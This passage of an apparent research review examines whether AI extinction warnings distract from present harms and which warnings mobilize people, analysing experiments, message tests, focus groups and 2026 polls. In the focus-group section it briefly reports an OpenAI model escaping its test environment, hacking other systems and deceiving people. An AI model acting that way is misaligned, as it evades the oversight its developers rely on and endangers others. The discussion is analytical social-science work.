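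The drop in Study 2 lies well outside this interval. Its P value implies a standard error of at most 0.15, and if both studies measured the same true effect, chance would produce a gap this wide only about once in a hundred times. A real difference between the studies may therefore have contributed. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while participants in Study 3 rated all of them. But with this many results to compare, one mismatch like this isn't very surprising.

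A simple average of the two impact estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to 0.05. The same average for likelihood is a rise of about 0.2. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which fits these numbers better than their title's unqualified claim that existential risk narratives "do not distract".

### What five headlines cannot show

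Participants saw their headlines once and answered immediately. Over months of coverage, distraction might grow as readers come to think of AI mainly as a possible catastrophe, or it might fade. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, which could explain why COVID-19 didn't displace concern about it as the 2008 recession had. Present harms from AI are newer to most people, so concern about them may be easier to displace.

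The design also added extinction headlines to an otherwise empty reading list. In a newspaper, such a story may run in place of one about fraud or biased software. Readers then lose whatever concern the other story would have raised, even if the extinction story does not itself reduce their concern about present harms. Only a direct comparison between the extinction group and the present-harms group would measure that loss.

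Another limit is that all four groups rated statements about existential risks. The survey therefore made the control group think about extinction too, in some cases just before they rated present harms. If thinking about extinction makes other harms seem smaller, this would have lowered the control group's ratings as well and hidden part of the effect.

Rating scales also let people call everything serious. The distraction hypothesis is about priority, or salience, and a person can rate biased software at 8 out of 10 both before and after reading about extinction but stop mentioning it to friends. Some of the data needed to study this may already exist. In Study 1, participants ranked AI's risks by impact, rated the importance of other social issues and could sign a petition for responsible AI. Study 2 added questions about AI policy. Hoes and Gilardi's published article focuses on capability,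 likelihood and impact, so it provides little evidence about priority and none about support for precaution.

### Space in the news

Newspapers and newscasts have limited room, so crowding out is more plausible in the news than in people's minds. COVID-19 did take space from other threats. Sisco and colleagues analyzed 82,000 news articles from 2019 and 2020 and found that more coverage of COVID-19 went with less coverage of climate change and terrorism, which were unrelated to the pandemic. Coverage of the economy and unemployment, which the pandemic directly affected, increased with coverage of COVID-19.

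Whether that result supports the distraction hypothesis depends on how editors handle AI coverage. If they treat extinction and present harms as parts of one story, more coverage of extinction should bring more coverage of present harms. If each paper has room for only one AI story a day, the two compete for space.

Existential risk was a small part of AI coverage between 2022 and 2024, so it could not have displaced much. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the news focused more on tangible present risks than on the dangers of superintelligence that public figures emphasized. They were more struck that environmental harms received even less coverage than existential risk. This finding best fits Bender's complaint about environmental destruction, but it can't show that coverage of existential risk caused the lack of environmental coverage. Reporters may have written little about data centers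 because the companies published little about the centers' energy and water use.

Coverage of extinction could also change how journalists write about present harms. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared AI news from before and after ChatGPT's release using frame semantics, a linguistic method that links words to the kind of situation they describe. After the release, the share of language describing warnings rose to as much as three times its earlier level, while the share describing someone in a bad situation fell to 61% of what it had been. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which.

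The fall in the predicament frame is the closest thing in the news to a sign of crowding out, because a predicament is something people already face, while a warning is about what may happen. However, the researchers could not explain the fall, and a warning can be about fraud as easily as extinction. The growth of vague references to "AI risks" may matter more, because a reader who sees only that phrase will supply an example from memory, such as a film about killer robots or a cousin who lost a job.

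The share of AI stories about present harms can also fall without their number falling. A newspaper might publish 20 stories about AI each week, eight about present harms and one about extinction. After a famous scientist warns of catastrophe, it might publish 30, ten about present harms and five about extinction. The share about present harms would fall from 40% to 33%, even though readers would get two more of those stories each week. The content analyses described earlier mostly report shares over long periods, so we can't use them to distinguish this case from real displacement. A better test would count stories about present harms week by week and check whether their number falls when extinction is in the headlines. September 2026, when extinction led the network news, would be a good month to study.

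### The attention of lawmakers and funders

Proponents care most about whether governments act, and legislatures have limited time. The direct evidence here comes from American lawmakers' own documents and hearings.

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analyzed reports from AI committees in 18 US states, which study the technology and recommend policy. They compared the risks that the reports mentioned with those in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals, which is central to most arguments about loss of control. If concern about extinction were crowding out present harms, there would probably be some sign of it in these reports.

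Instead, the reports discussed AI's benefits more than its risks, and what they said about risks was often brief and unspecific. In these states, hopes for economic growth seem more likely than fear of extinction to draw the committees' attention away from present harms. This evidence is limited, though, because state committees deal with schools, hospitals and local agencies, while extinction is a subject for national governments and international summits.

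Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that they used stories about AI's past and future to make some forms of regulation seem unworkable or even anti-American. The industry's dominance supports part of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. But the hearings also covered present harms, and two of the six were about journalism and election deepfakes.

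It is harder to show that talk of extinction gave the industry its dominance. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing down the dangers. Leach, drawing on work by Waldman, describes a similar history in technology, where information industry executives promoted their own view of privacy in more than 15 hearings of another Senate committee between 2015 and 2020. Congress hardly discussed AI extinction then, so the industry evidently did not need to raise it to be heard.

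Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the other three effects in the argument. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They found little evidence that AI companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. That point is weaker in late 2026 than when they wrote it, because Anthropic's chief executive, who warns of catastrophe, now receives a much larger share of the coverage of AI leaders.

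As evidence that extinction risk has not crowded out present harms in policy, Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. The main counterexample is the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasized existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits spend more time on global warming than on local air pollution. These few examples from 2023 and 2024 show that policymakers could attend to both kinds of danger, but they don't show whether policymakers would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

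Evidence on funders is weaker still. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that organizations working on AI's present harms continued to receive funding as interest in existential risk grew, and that Google searches for AI ethics held steady or increased. Competition may not show up in total funding, because most of the new money may have gone to one side. A better comparison would track individual foundations over several years to see whether those that began funding existential risk research cut their grants for work on bias, privacy or labor.

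Some trade-offs remain even if public concern about both present harms and extinction risk grows. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which would help with present harms but might do little to prevent a catastrophe. Independent testing before release could serve both purposes, depending on what the testers look for. A small regulator would have to divide its staff between checking hiring software for discrimination and checking whether new models can evade their operators' control.

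## Which warnings make people willing to act?

Signing a petition, calling a representative or joining a march takes more effort than worrying about AI. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from the British research group Social Change Lab, uses the term "mobilization gap" for the difference between concern and action. Majorities tell pollsters they want stronger rules on AI, yet few join campaigns for them. So even if extinction stories don't reduce concern about present harms, as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments mostly suggest, such stories could still be a poor way to get people to act.

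Warnings about extinction ranked last in the two studies that compared them with other warnings. Both studies report relative scores, however, so a warning can rank last and still persuade people. In a third study, articles about AI catastrophe raised support for regulation compared with a control group.

### How maximum difference scaling works

Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, ranks messages by making people choose between them. Suppose a researcher shows someone these four invented messages:

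- **Jobs:** "AI could be doing your job within five years."
- **Children:** "Children are confiding in chatbots instead of their parents."
- **Weapons:** "AI could help terrorists build a biological weapon."
- **Extinction:** "AI could wipe out humanity."

The respondent sees four messages, about children, extinction, jobs and weapons, and picks the most and least compelling. If she picks children as most compelling and extinction as least, the researcher learns how she would order five of the six pairs, every pair except jobs versus weapons. The researcher then repeats the exercise with other sets of four.

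If 100 people answered this one question, the results might look like this:

| Message | Chosen as most compelling | Chosen as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Jobs | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

The score here is the first number minus the second. (Researchers often use a statistical model instead, but the logic is the same.) The scores always add up to zero, so unless all four messages tie, at least one must score below zero, even if all four would have persuaded everyone. The −40 for extinction therefore doesn't show that the message put anybody off. All 100 people might have signed a petition after reading it, or none might have signed after reading any of the four. Researchers need a control group to find out whether a message backfires.

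Because MaxDiff forces people to choose, it is better suited to questions of priority than the rating scales Hoes and Gilardi used.

### Jobs and children first, extinction last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) used a MaxDiff survey to find out which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 people on October 20 and 21, 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, so they saw each message three or four times.

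Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages are a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. One mental health message, in which a user describes a chatbot as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which was about zero without it. A better-written extinction message might also have scored higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how they presented it.

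The result for weapons complicates the contrast between everyday harms and catastrophes. A weapon of mass destruction made with AI is also a future catastrophe, yet messages about such weapons did particularly well with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues think current worries about global security raised the scores.

The four researchers work for organizations with an interest in the answer. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilize the public on AI risk, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so the result goes against their own experience. But the foundation had singled out jobs and relationships as promising themes after its own survey in June 2025, and the message test supported a strategy it was already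 developing.

There is also a gap between finding a message compelling and acting on it. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Climate campaigners have found a similar gap. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) ran a field trial with the protest group Extinction Rebellion on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people had told the researchers that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but the ads with the strongest results urged people to act and showed images of climate damage. The trial measured only engagement with ads, but that is closer to behavior than a survey answer is.

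### Death, exponential growth and personal relevance

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail. They acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Other findings allow a partial check of the three reasons.

Their first explanation is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defensive, so they hold on to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. If that were the main obstacle, other messages about death should fail too. But the weapons messages did better than the extinction messages, and the children's theme did well even though focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The theory also predicts that readers will reject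 the warning, but Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made readers rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe.

The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. If the length of tasks an AI system can complete doubles every four months, a system that can complete a one-hour task today will be able to complete a 64-hour task in two years. Someone who expects it to gain an hour every four months will guess seven hours. This bias could make warnings of rapid loss of control sound absurd, and it fits the finding that the public expects slower progress than specialists do. However, predictions of mass job losses also depend on fast progress, and the messages about jobs scored highest.

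Personal relevance fits the results better. Trippenbach and colleagues base this third explanation on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Remembering a warning isn't the same as being willing to act on it, but climate research also suggests that personal relevance matters. Sinclair et al. (2025), in *Behavioral Interventions Motivate Action to Address Climate Change*, compared many ways of encouraging action and found that the best ones worked through at least two psychological mechanisms, such as asking people to imagine a future scenario involving themselves or people close to them.

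If personal relevance is the problem, writers can address it by putting recognizable people in stories about the future. Trippenbach and colleagues are more pessimistic, and suggest that much of the population may be unable to engage with warnings of extinction at all. Their own example of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film that showed Americans a nuclear war and influenced public opinion, makes that doubtful. They argue that Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War had made nuclear war imaginable. This supports the importance of personal relevance, but it weakens the idea that people shut out any message about mass death.

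### What a score of 14 means

Social Change Lab tested a wider range of warnings in March 2026, in a preregistered randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), an article written partly from inside the group, reports that the trial compared 11 arguments about AI. Environmental damage did most for people's willingness to act, job losses ranked much lower, and extinction came last. A forum post by a technology entrepreneur, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, gives some of the scores:

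| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction's score of 14 is its position on an index where the strongest argument scores 100, not the percentage of people willing to act. Its meaning depends on what zero stands for, which the post doesn't explain. Researchers often set the weakest message to zero, but extinction came last and still scored 14. Zero could stand for people who read no argument, or the index could average several measures on which extinction wasn't always last.

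Suppose zero on the index is the control group, whose members rate their willingness to act at 3.00 on average on a 7-point scale. If the environmental argument raised this to 3.50, a score of 14 would put the extinction argument at 3.07, a positive effect but only a seventh as large. If the environmental argument raised it only to 3.10, the extinction argument would be at about 3.01 and would still score 14. The index can show which argument raised willingness more, but not whether any of them raised it much.

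The exact ranking is also uncertain. If each person read one argument and a control group read none, there were about 290 people in each group. A difference between two groups would then have to be about 0.16 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is larger than the effects of most risk messages on policy views. The difference between the top and bottom arguments is probably real, but neighboring arguments could easily be in the wrong order by chance.

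More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. This is valuable because most research on AI messages measures only stated intentions. But the post gives only the overall figure, so it doesn't show which arguments led people to sign, or how many would have signed without reading anything.

There are reasons to be cautious about these accounts. The post credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that an extinction story has no survivor to root for, but that isn't one of their three explanations. Social Change Lab also has its own interests. Its funding proposal lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors, and the Waging Nonviolence article reports that the fund now puts more than a third of its grants into groups organizing around data centers and AI. A result that favors environmental arguments suits that donor.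 Preregistration limits how much such interests could affect the analysis, but it doesn't limit their effect on the choice or wording of the arguments.

The post argues that protests confirm the trial's findings. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes far less time than joining a march. The march also seems to have had several aims. The summary in MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) describes a London march that month by a coalition that wanted citizens' assemblies and stronger safeguards as well as a global pause.

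People worried about a data center can also write to the local officials who must approve its planning application and water permit. Seattle adopted a moratorium after residents sent its council more than 96,000 emails, according to Waging Nonviolence. People who fear extinction have no such official to write to, which could explain some of the difference in turnout even if the two dangers worried people equally.

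### Fear, hope and anger

Johanna Roniger tested different ways of writing about AI catastrophe in an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford, and summarized it in a forum post, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Three groups each read an article explaining that future AI could lead to catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it escapes their control. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. There was also a control group.

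| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Rose most after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Rose after all three articles, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause | Rose most after the fearful article |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Rose slightly after the fearful and hopeful articles |

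The fearful article raised the share of people who rated the risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who rated it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. If warnings of extinction mainly made people defensive, one would expect the opposite. However, readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, so some may have resisted it.

Hope seems to have helped in a different way. Average support for regulation was highest after the hopeful article, although its lead over the other two could be due to chance. Roniger attributes at least part of this to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work. An article on the website Resilience describes the same pattern in earlier research on persuasion, where appeals to fear only really work if they also make people feel that something can be done. Similarly, a FrameWorks Institute (2026) toolkit for people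 who write about AI recommends showing who designs and uses the systems and leading readers towards collective solutions.

Roniger warns that she tested too many things without strong hypotheses. She also wrote only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could have affected the results. The experiment had no article about jobs or bias, so it can't show how warnings of extinction compare with warnings of present harms. The experiment is still the best evidence here that warnings of catastrophe can raise support for precaution, because it had a control group.

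Anger may matter more than fear or hope. In Social Change Lab's trial, it was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. This is a correlation, and people already inclined to protest may get angry more easily. Stronger evidence comes from two national American experiments in which the economist Stantcheva and colleagues showed participants videos that produced particular emotions. Anger affected policy views much more than fear did. But the policies were on subjects such as trade, immigration and redistribution, and the researchers measured opinions rather than actions.

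If anger does drive action on AI, extinction warnings have a disadvantage when they describe the danger as something that will just happen, because people need someone to be angry with. A story about a company that released a model after ignoring its own safety staff gives them someone to blame, and it can be about catastrophic risk as easily as fraud. Nobody seems to have compared these two ways of presenting catastrophic risk.

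### Vivid stories about victims

Writers usually describe extinction in numbers and abstractions. A study led by Tabi Ward, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, suggests that this weakens the message. The researchers wrote short stories about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another with statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants from the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story and rated their concern before and after.

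Concern rose after every story, and it was slightly higher after stories about individuals than after statistics (0.06 points, p = 0.016). This difference was no longer significant in a mediation analysis that held constant how vivid people found the stories. Vividness may therefore have produced the extra concern, but people who were more worried may also have remembered the story as more vivid.

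The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only hypothetical story; the others came from news reports. A story about a future danger can therefore be as compelling as stories about present ones if it shows what happens to one person. But a nerve agent is a familiar kind of weapon, and the study didn't include a story about losing control of AI, which is harder to turn into a scene.

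### From current problems to future ones

Campaigners could also try to lead people from dangers they already recognize to ones they don't. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The firm ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds, in July and August 2026. Its recommended script has four steps:

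1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centers, privacy and harm to children.
2. Emerging problems, with a real case in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious calls it the Hugging Face incident, after the company whose website hosts AI models.
3. Future problems, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI that threatens humanity by itself.
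4. Specific rules, such as government testing, incident reports and a way to shut AI down in a crisis.

This script worked with men and women of both ideologies. A comparison of the two rounds suggests that it worked because of its evidence for catastrophic risk rather than its order. Engagious expected from the start to have to begin with current concerns, and in the first round it then argued for catastrophic risk by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the escaped model. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and future risks no longer sounded like scaremongering.

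The real incident probably had more effect than the sequence, because starting with current problems hadn't been enough in July. An incident can show that a danger isn't beyond today's systems, which an executive's warning can't do. But the incident's effect is uncertain because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The earlier claim had failed because people who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber.

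Focus groups are useful for learning why a message fails, but they are small, and their members influence one another. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the dial scores. No group heard the future problems first, so the tests can't show that leading with extinction would have done worse.

Participants in the first round supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", and some conservative men worried that American rules wouldn't bind China. Most of those men backed a binding international agreement.

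### An audience that came to hear about extinction

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened the Harvard event in March 2026 with a talk of about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns of human extinction from AI. He then answered questions from the audience and from a moderator, who raised counterarguments. Soares also wrote the survey report, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, with one co-author.

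About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median jumped 20 points by moving up one range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer both times.

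Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger shift wasn't just a result of starting lower. But participants reported their prior familiarity only after the event, when having just learned a lot may have changed how they judged it.

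People's estimates could have changed because they wanted to please the speaker or because they answered the same questions twice. Randomly assigning half the audience to answer only before the talk and the other half only afterwards would remove the repetition, though not the social pressure. Comparing them with people at an unrelated lecture would help to show what the talk itself added.

Self-selection is a bigger problem when asking who will act. If some people avoid any mention of mass death, they probably stayed away from a talk with that title. The event can show that a warning of extinction doesn't make everyone defensive, but it can't show how common defensiveness is among people who read the same warning in a newspaper. The survey also had no question about whether people planned to act, and 93% of respondents already agreed that the risk should be a global priority before Soares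 spoke.

### Do extinction warnings fail only as an opening?

Extinction warnings are probably weak as short, one-off appeals to the general public. Trippenbach et al. and Social Change Lab both found this, in different countries and with different methods. But neither study shows that the warnings backfire, and Roniger's experiment is evidence that they don't.

It is plausible that extinction warnings fail only as an opening message, but this has not been tested. A test would need five groups, who would read about jobs and then extinction, the same texts in reverse order, only the jobs text, only the extinction text, or neither. If about a quarter of people sign a petition, as in the British trial, detecting a rise of five percentage points would take roughly 1,250 people per group, or 6,250 in all. Most of the existing evidence also predates the incidents of 2026. If a real escape made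 loss of control believable to the conservatives Engagious studied, extinction warnings may already work better as an opening than they did in October 2025.

The right warning to open with may also depend on what campaigners want people to support. For independent testing or incident reports, a warning about jobs or children may be enough, since Engagious found support for such rules among people who didn't fear a catastrophe. A pause in AI development is harder to justify by pointing to harmful chatbots, and Roniger's fearful article had its clearest advantage on support for a pause. The two studies that ranked extinction last didn't measure support for a pause separately.

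## Did opinion move when the news did?

The experiments in earlier sections measured what people thought minutes after they read a text researchers had chosen. In September 2026, warnings of human extinction became top news stories, and pollsters soon asked Americans about them. If alarming stories also raise concern and support for precaution outside experiments, both should be higher in polls taken after that month than in polls taken before it.

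The polls are weaker evidence of a shift in opinion than the headlines suggested. Large majorities voiced concern that autumn, but most pollsters were asking their questions for the first time, so their results couldn't show a change. Where a pollster had asked the same thing before, concern had often grown well before September, and answers to the one general question asked both before and after that month hardly changed. Worry about extinction is higher than in 2023, at least among liberals, but the polls can't show that the increase happened in September.

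### What entered the news in 2026

The OpenAI model's escape from its test environment was public by August 2026, but most people in Engagious's focus groups hadn't heard of it.

September's warnings received wider coverage. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, reports that a senior safety researcher then put the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, and that CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios covered it. The Center for AI Safety's September newsletter, *AISN #81*, identifies the researcher as Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead. The Express Tribune reported that by mid-September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk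 had called for slower development of advanced AI, while President Trump played down the danger.

### The polls that followed

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation. The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity was "almost certain" to 17% of them, significant to 20% and moderate to 26%. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

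The CBS News poll of 18 September found a preference for slowing AI over stopping it. It also found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that pessimism about the technology outweighed optimism.

The Associated Press and NORC's polling center, AP-NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September and published the results on 8 October. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. According to Fortune, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

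In the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September, 73% voiced concern about human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The question asked about AI that could "potentially" threaten survival, which is a low bar because people can be somewhat concerned about a possibility without expecting it. Besides the 86% support for independent safety standards, International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% chose the reverse.

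Two YouGov reports are the best sign that the September news had some effect on opinion. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll of 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared the same month, after a week of warnings. However, YouGov had also found concern rising more than a year earlier.

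### Questions that pollsters asked more than once

To measure change in opinion, a pollster has to ask similar people the same question at different times. Our World in Data notes that long-running surveys of this kind are rare for AI and that most surveys capture only one moment.

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), written with Bentley University, tracks whether people think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac asks a similar question about people's day-to-day lives. Of the three, only Quinnipiac has a result from after Coxon's resignation.

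| Series | 2025 | 2026, before September | Late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 50% | 52% (June) | – |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 31% | 39% | – |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April) | 55% (March) | 53% |

Quinnipiac's figure rose 11 points before September and then fell two. The March poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's margin was about the same, the margin for the difference between the two polls is 3.3 × √2, or about 4.7 points. The true change since March is therefore probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three.

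Polls this precise can roughly test the experimental results. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement raised demand for government action by 6.7 points. If September's news had moved national opinion on Quinnipiac's question that much, two polls of this size would have had about an 80% chance of detecting it, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a shift half as large. Quinnipiac's question is also a poor match for the news, because someone frightened by talk of extinction might still expect AI to do more good than harm in daily life.

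Many of the people behind the earlier rise in pessimism may also have had no view before, rather than a positive one. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people who gave Quinnipiac no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm from AI fell only from 38% to 34%.

The three series also differ for the first half of 2026, when CARMA found that news coverage of AI was turning more negative. Gallup and Quinnipiac recorded large increases in pessimism, while Pew's figure barely changed. Pew asks how people feel and the other two ask what they expect AI to do, which may explain some of the gap. Pew's only big jump, from 38% to 52%, came between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared. Dreksler and colleagues had already found mixed evidence in 2025 on whether sentiment was worsening.

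YouGov has the longest series of polls on extinction. In April 2023 it asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That share was 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 36% a year later (MarketingProfs). In June 2025 YouGov found that it had risen again since March.

By September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity depended heavily on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that it had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023 but had gone from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Since concern fell in 2024 and was climbing again in 2025, some of the liberals' 19-point increase may predate the events of 2026. Conservatives' concern may also have fallen and risen again, which a comparison of two dates would miss.

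### How the wording changes the result

Polls on the pace of AI could easily mislead someone who reads them as a single trend. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), 49% of Americans thought development was too fast. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% thought so in a Fox News poll in January 2026. The figure was 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026), then 64% in the AP-NORC poll. That trend would mean that Americans grew steadily more alarmed until May and then calmed down during the most frightening month of AI news so far.

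The four surveys used different samples and answer options. In the AIMS survey, 19% said they were uncertain, while YouGov's three answers about pace add up to 100%. If we leave out the uncertain AIMS respondents, about 60% of the rest thought AI was moving too fast, close to the Fox News figure almost three years later.

Support for a pause depends even more on how the question is asked. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that support ranged from 58% to 61% across the three versions of the question YouGov tested in April 2023. It then ran its own poll of 2,444 adults and estimated support at 51%, with 25% opposed.

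Researchers at Rethink Priorities attribute their lower figure to more neutral wording. They mentioned only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly described the views of leaders who disagreed, while one YouGov version gave the number of signers as more than a thousand. But adding the critics' reply hardly lowered support in YouGov's test. The difference in samples could also account for part of the gap, since Rethink Priorities recruited people through Prolific and weighted the answers to match the population.

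Other polls used very different questions:

| Survey | What people could support | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | A six-month pause | 69% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 58–61% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | A pause on some kinds of AI research, with both sides' views | 51% |
| The Express Tribune on Politico's poll, September 2026 | Pausing because AI is "good enough", or continuing for its benefits | 48% |
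| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stopping until experts can evaluate safety, as one of four options | 30% |

Support for a pause appears to fall by more than half from the highest figure to the lowest, but the lowest comes from a question that also let people choose slowing down. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the 2023 letter, surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025 and found just under two-thirds in favor of an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The institute is an advocacy group with an interest in that result, though any pollster would probably find high support with a question that offered only a pause.

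People also tend to agree with whatever statement they see. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposing it. These shares add up to 108%, so the wording of the question must account for at least eight points.

Poll results also depend on the time horizon. Rethink Priorities found that 9% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov set no time limit and found that 44% thought it very or somewhat likely. In October 2025 a Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, cited by SmarterArticles, found that 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. But Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between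 29 May and 3 June 2026 thought extinction likely. A fall of 26 points in eight months is hard to believe, given how other measures of concern moved.

Some changes of wording make no difference. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and randomly varied whether a statement about the need for careful management referred to AI, robots or both. More than 80% agreed, and the differences between versions could easily have been due to chance. The label seems to matter less than the options and arguments presented with it.

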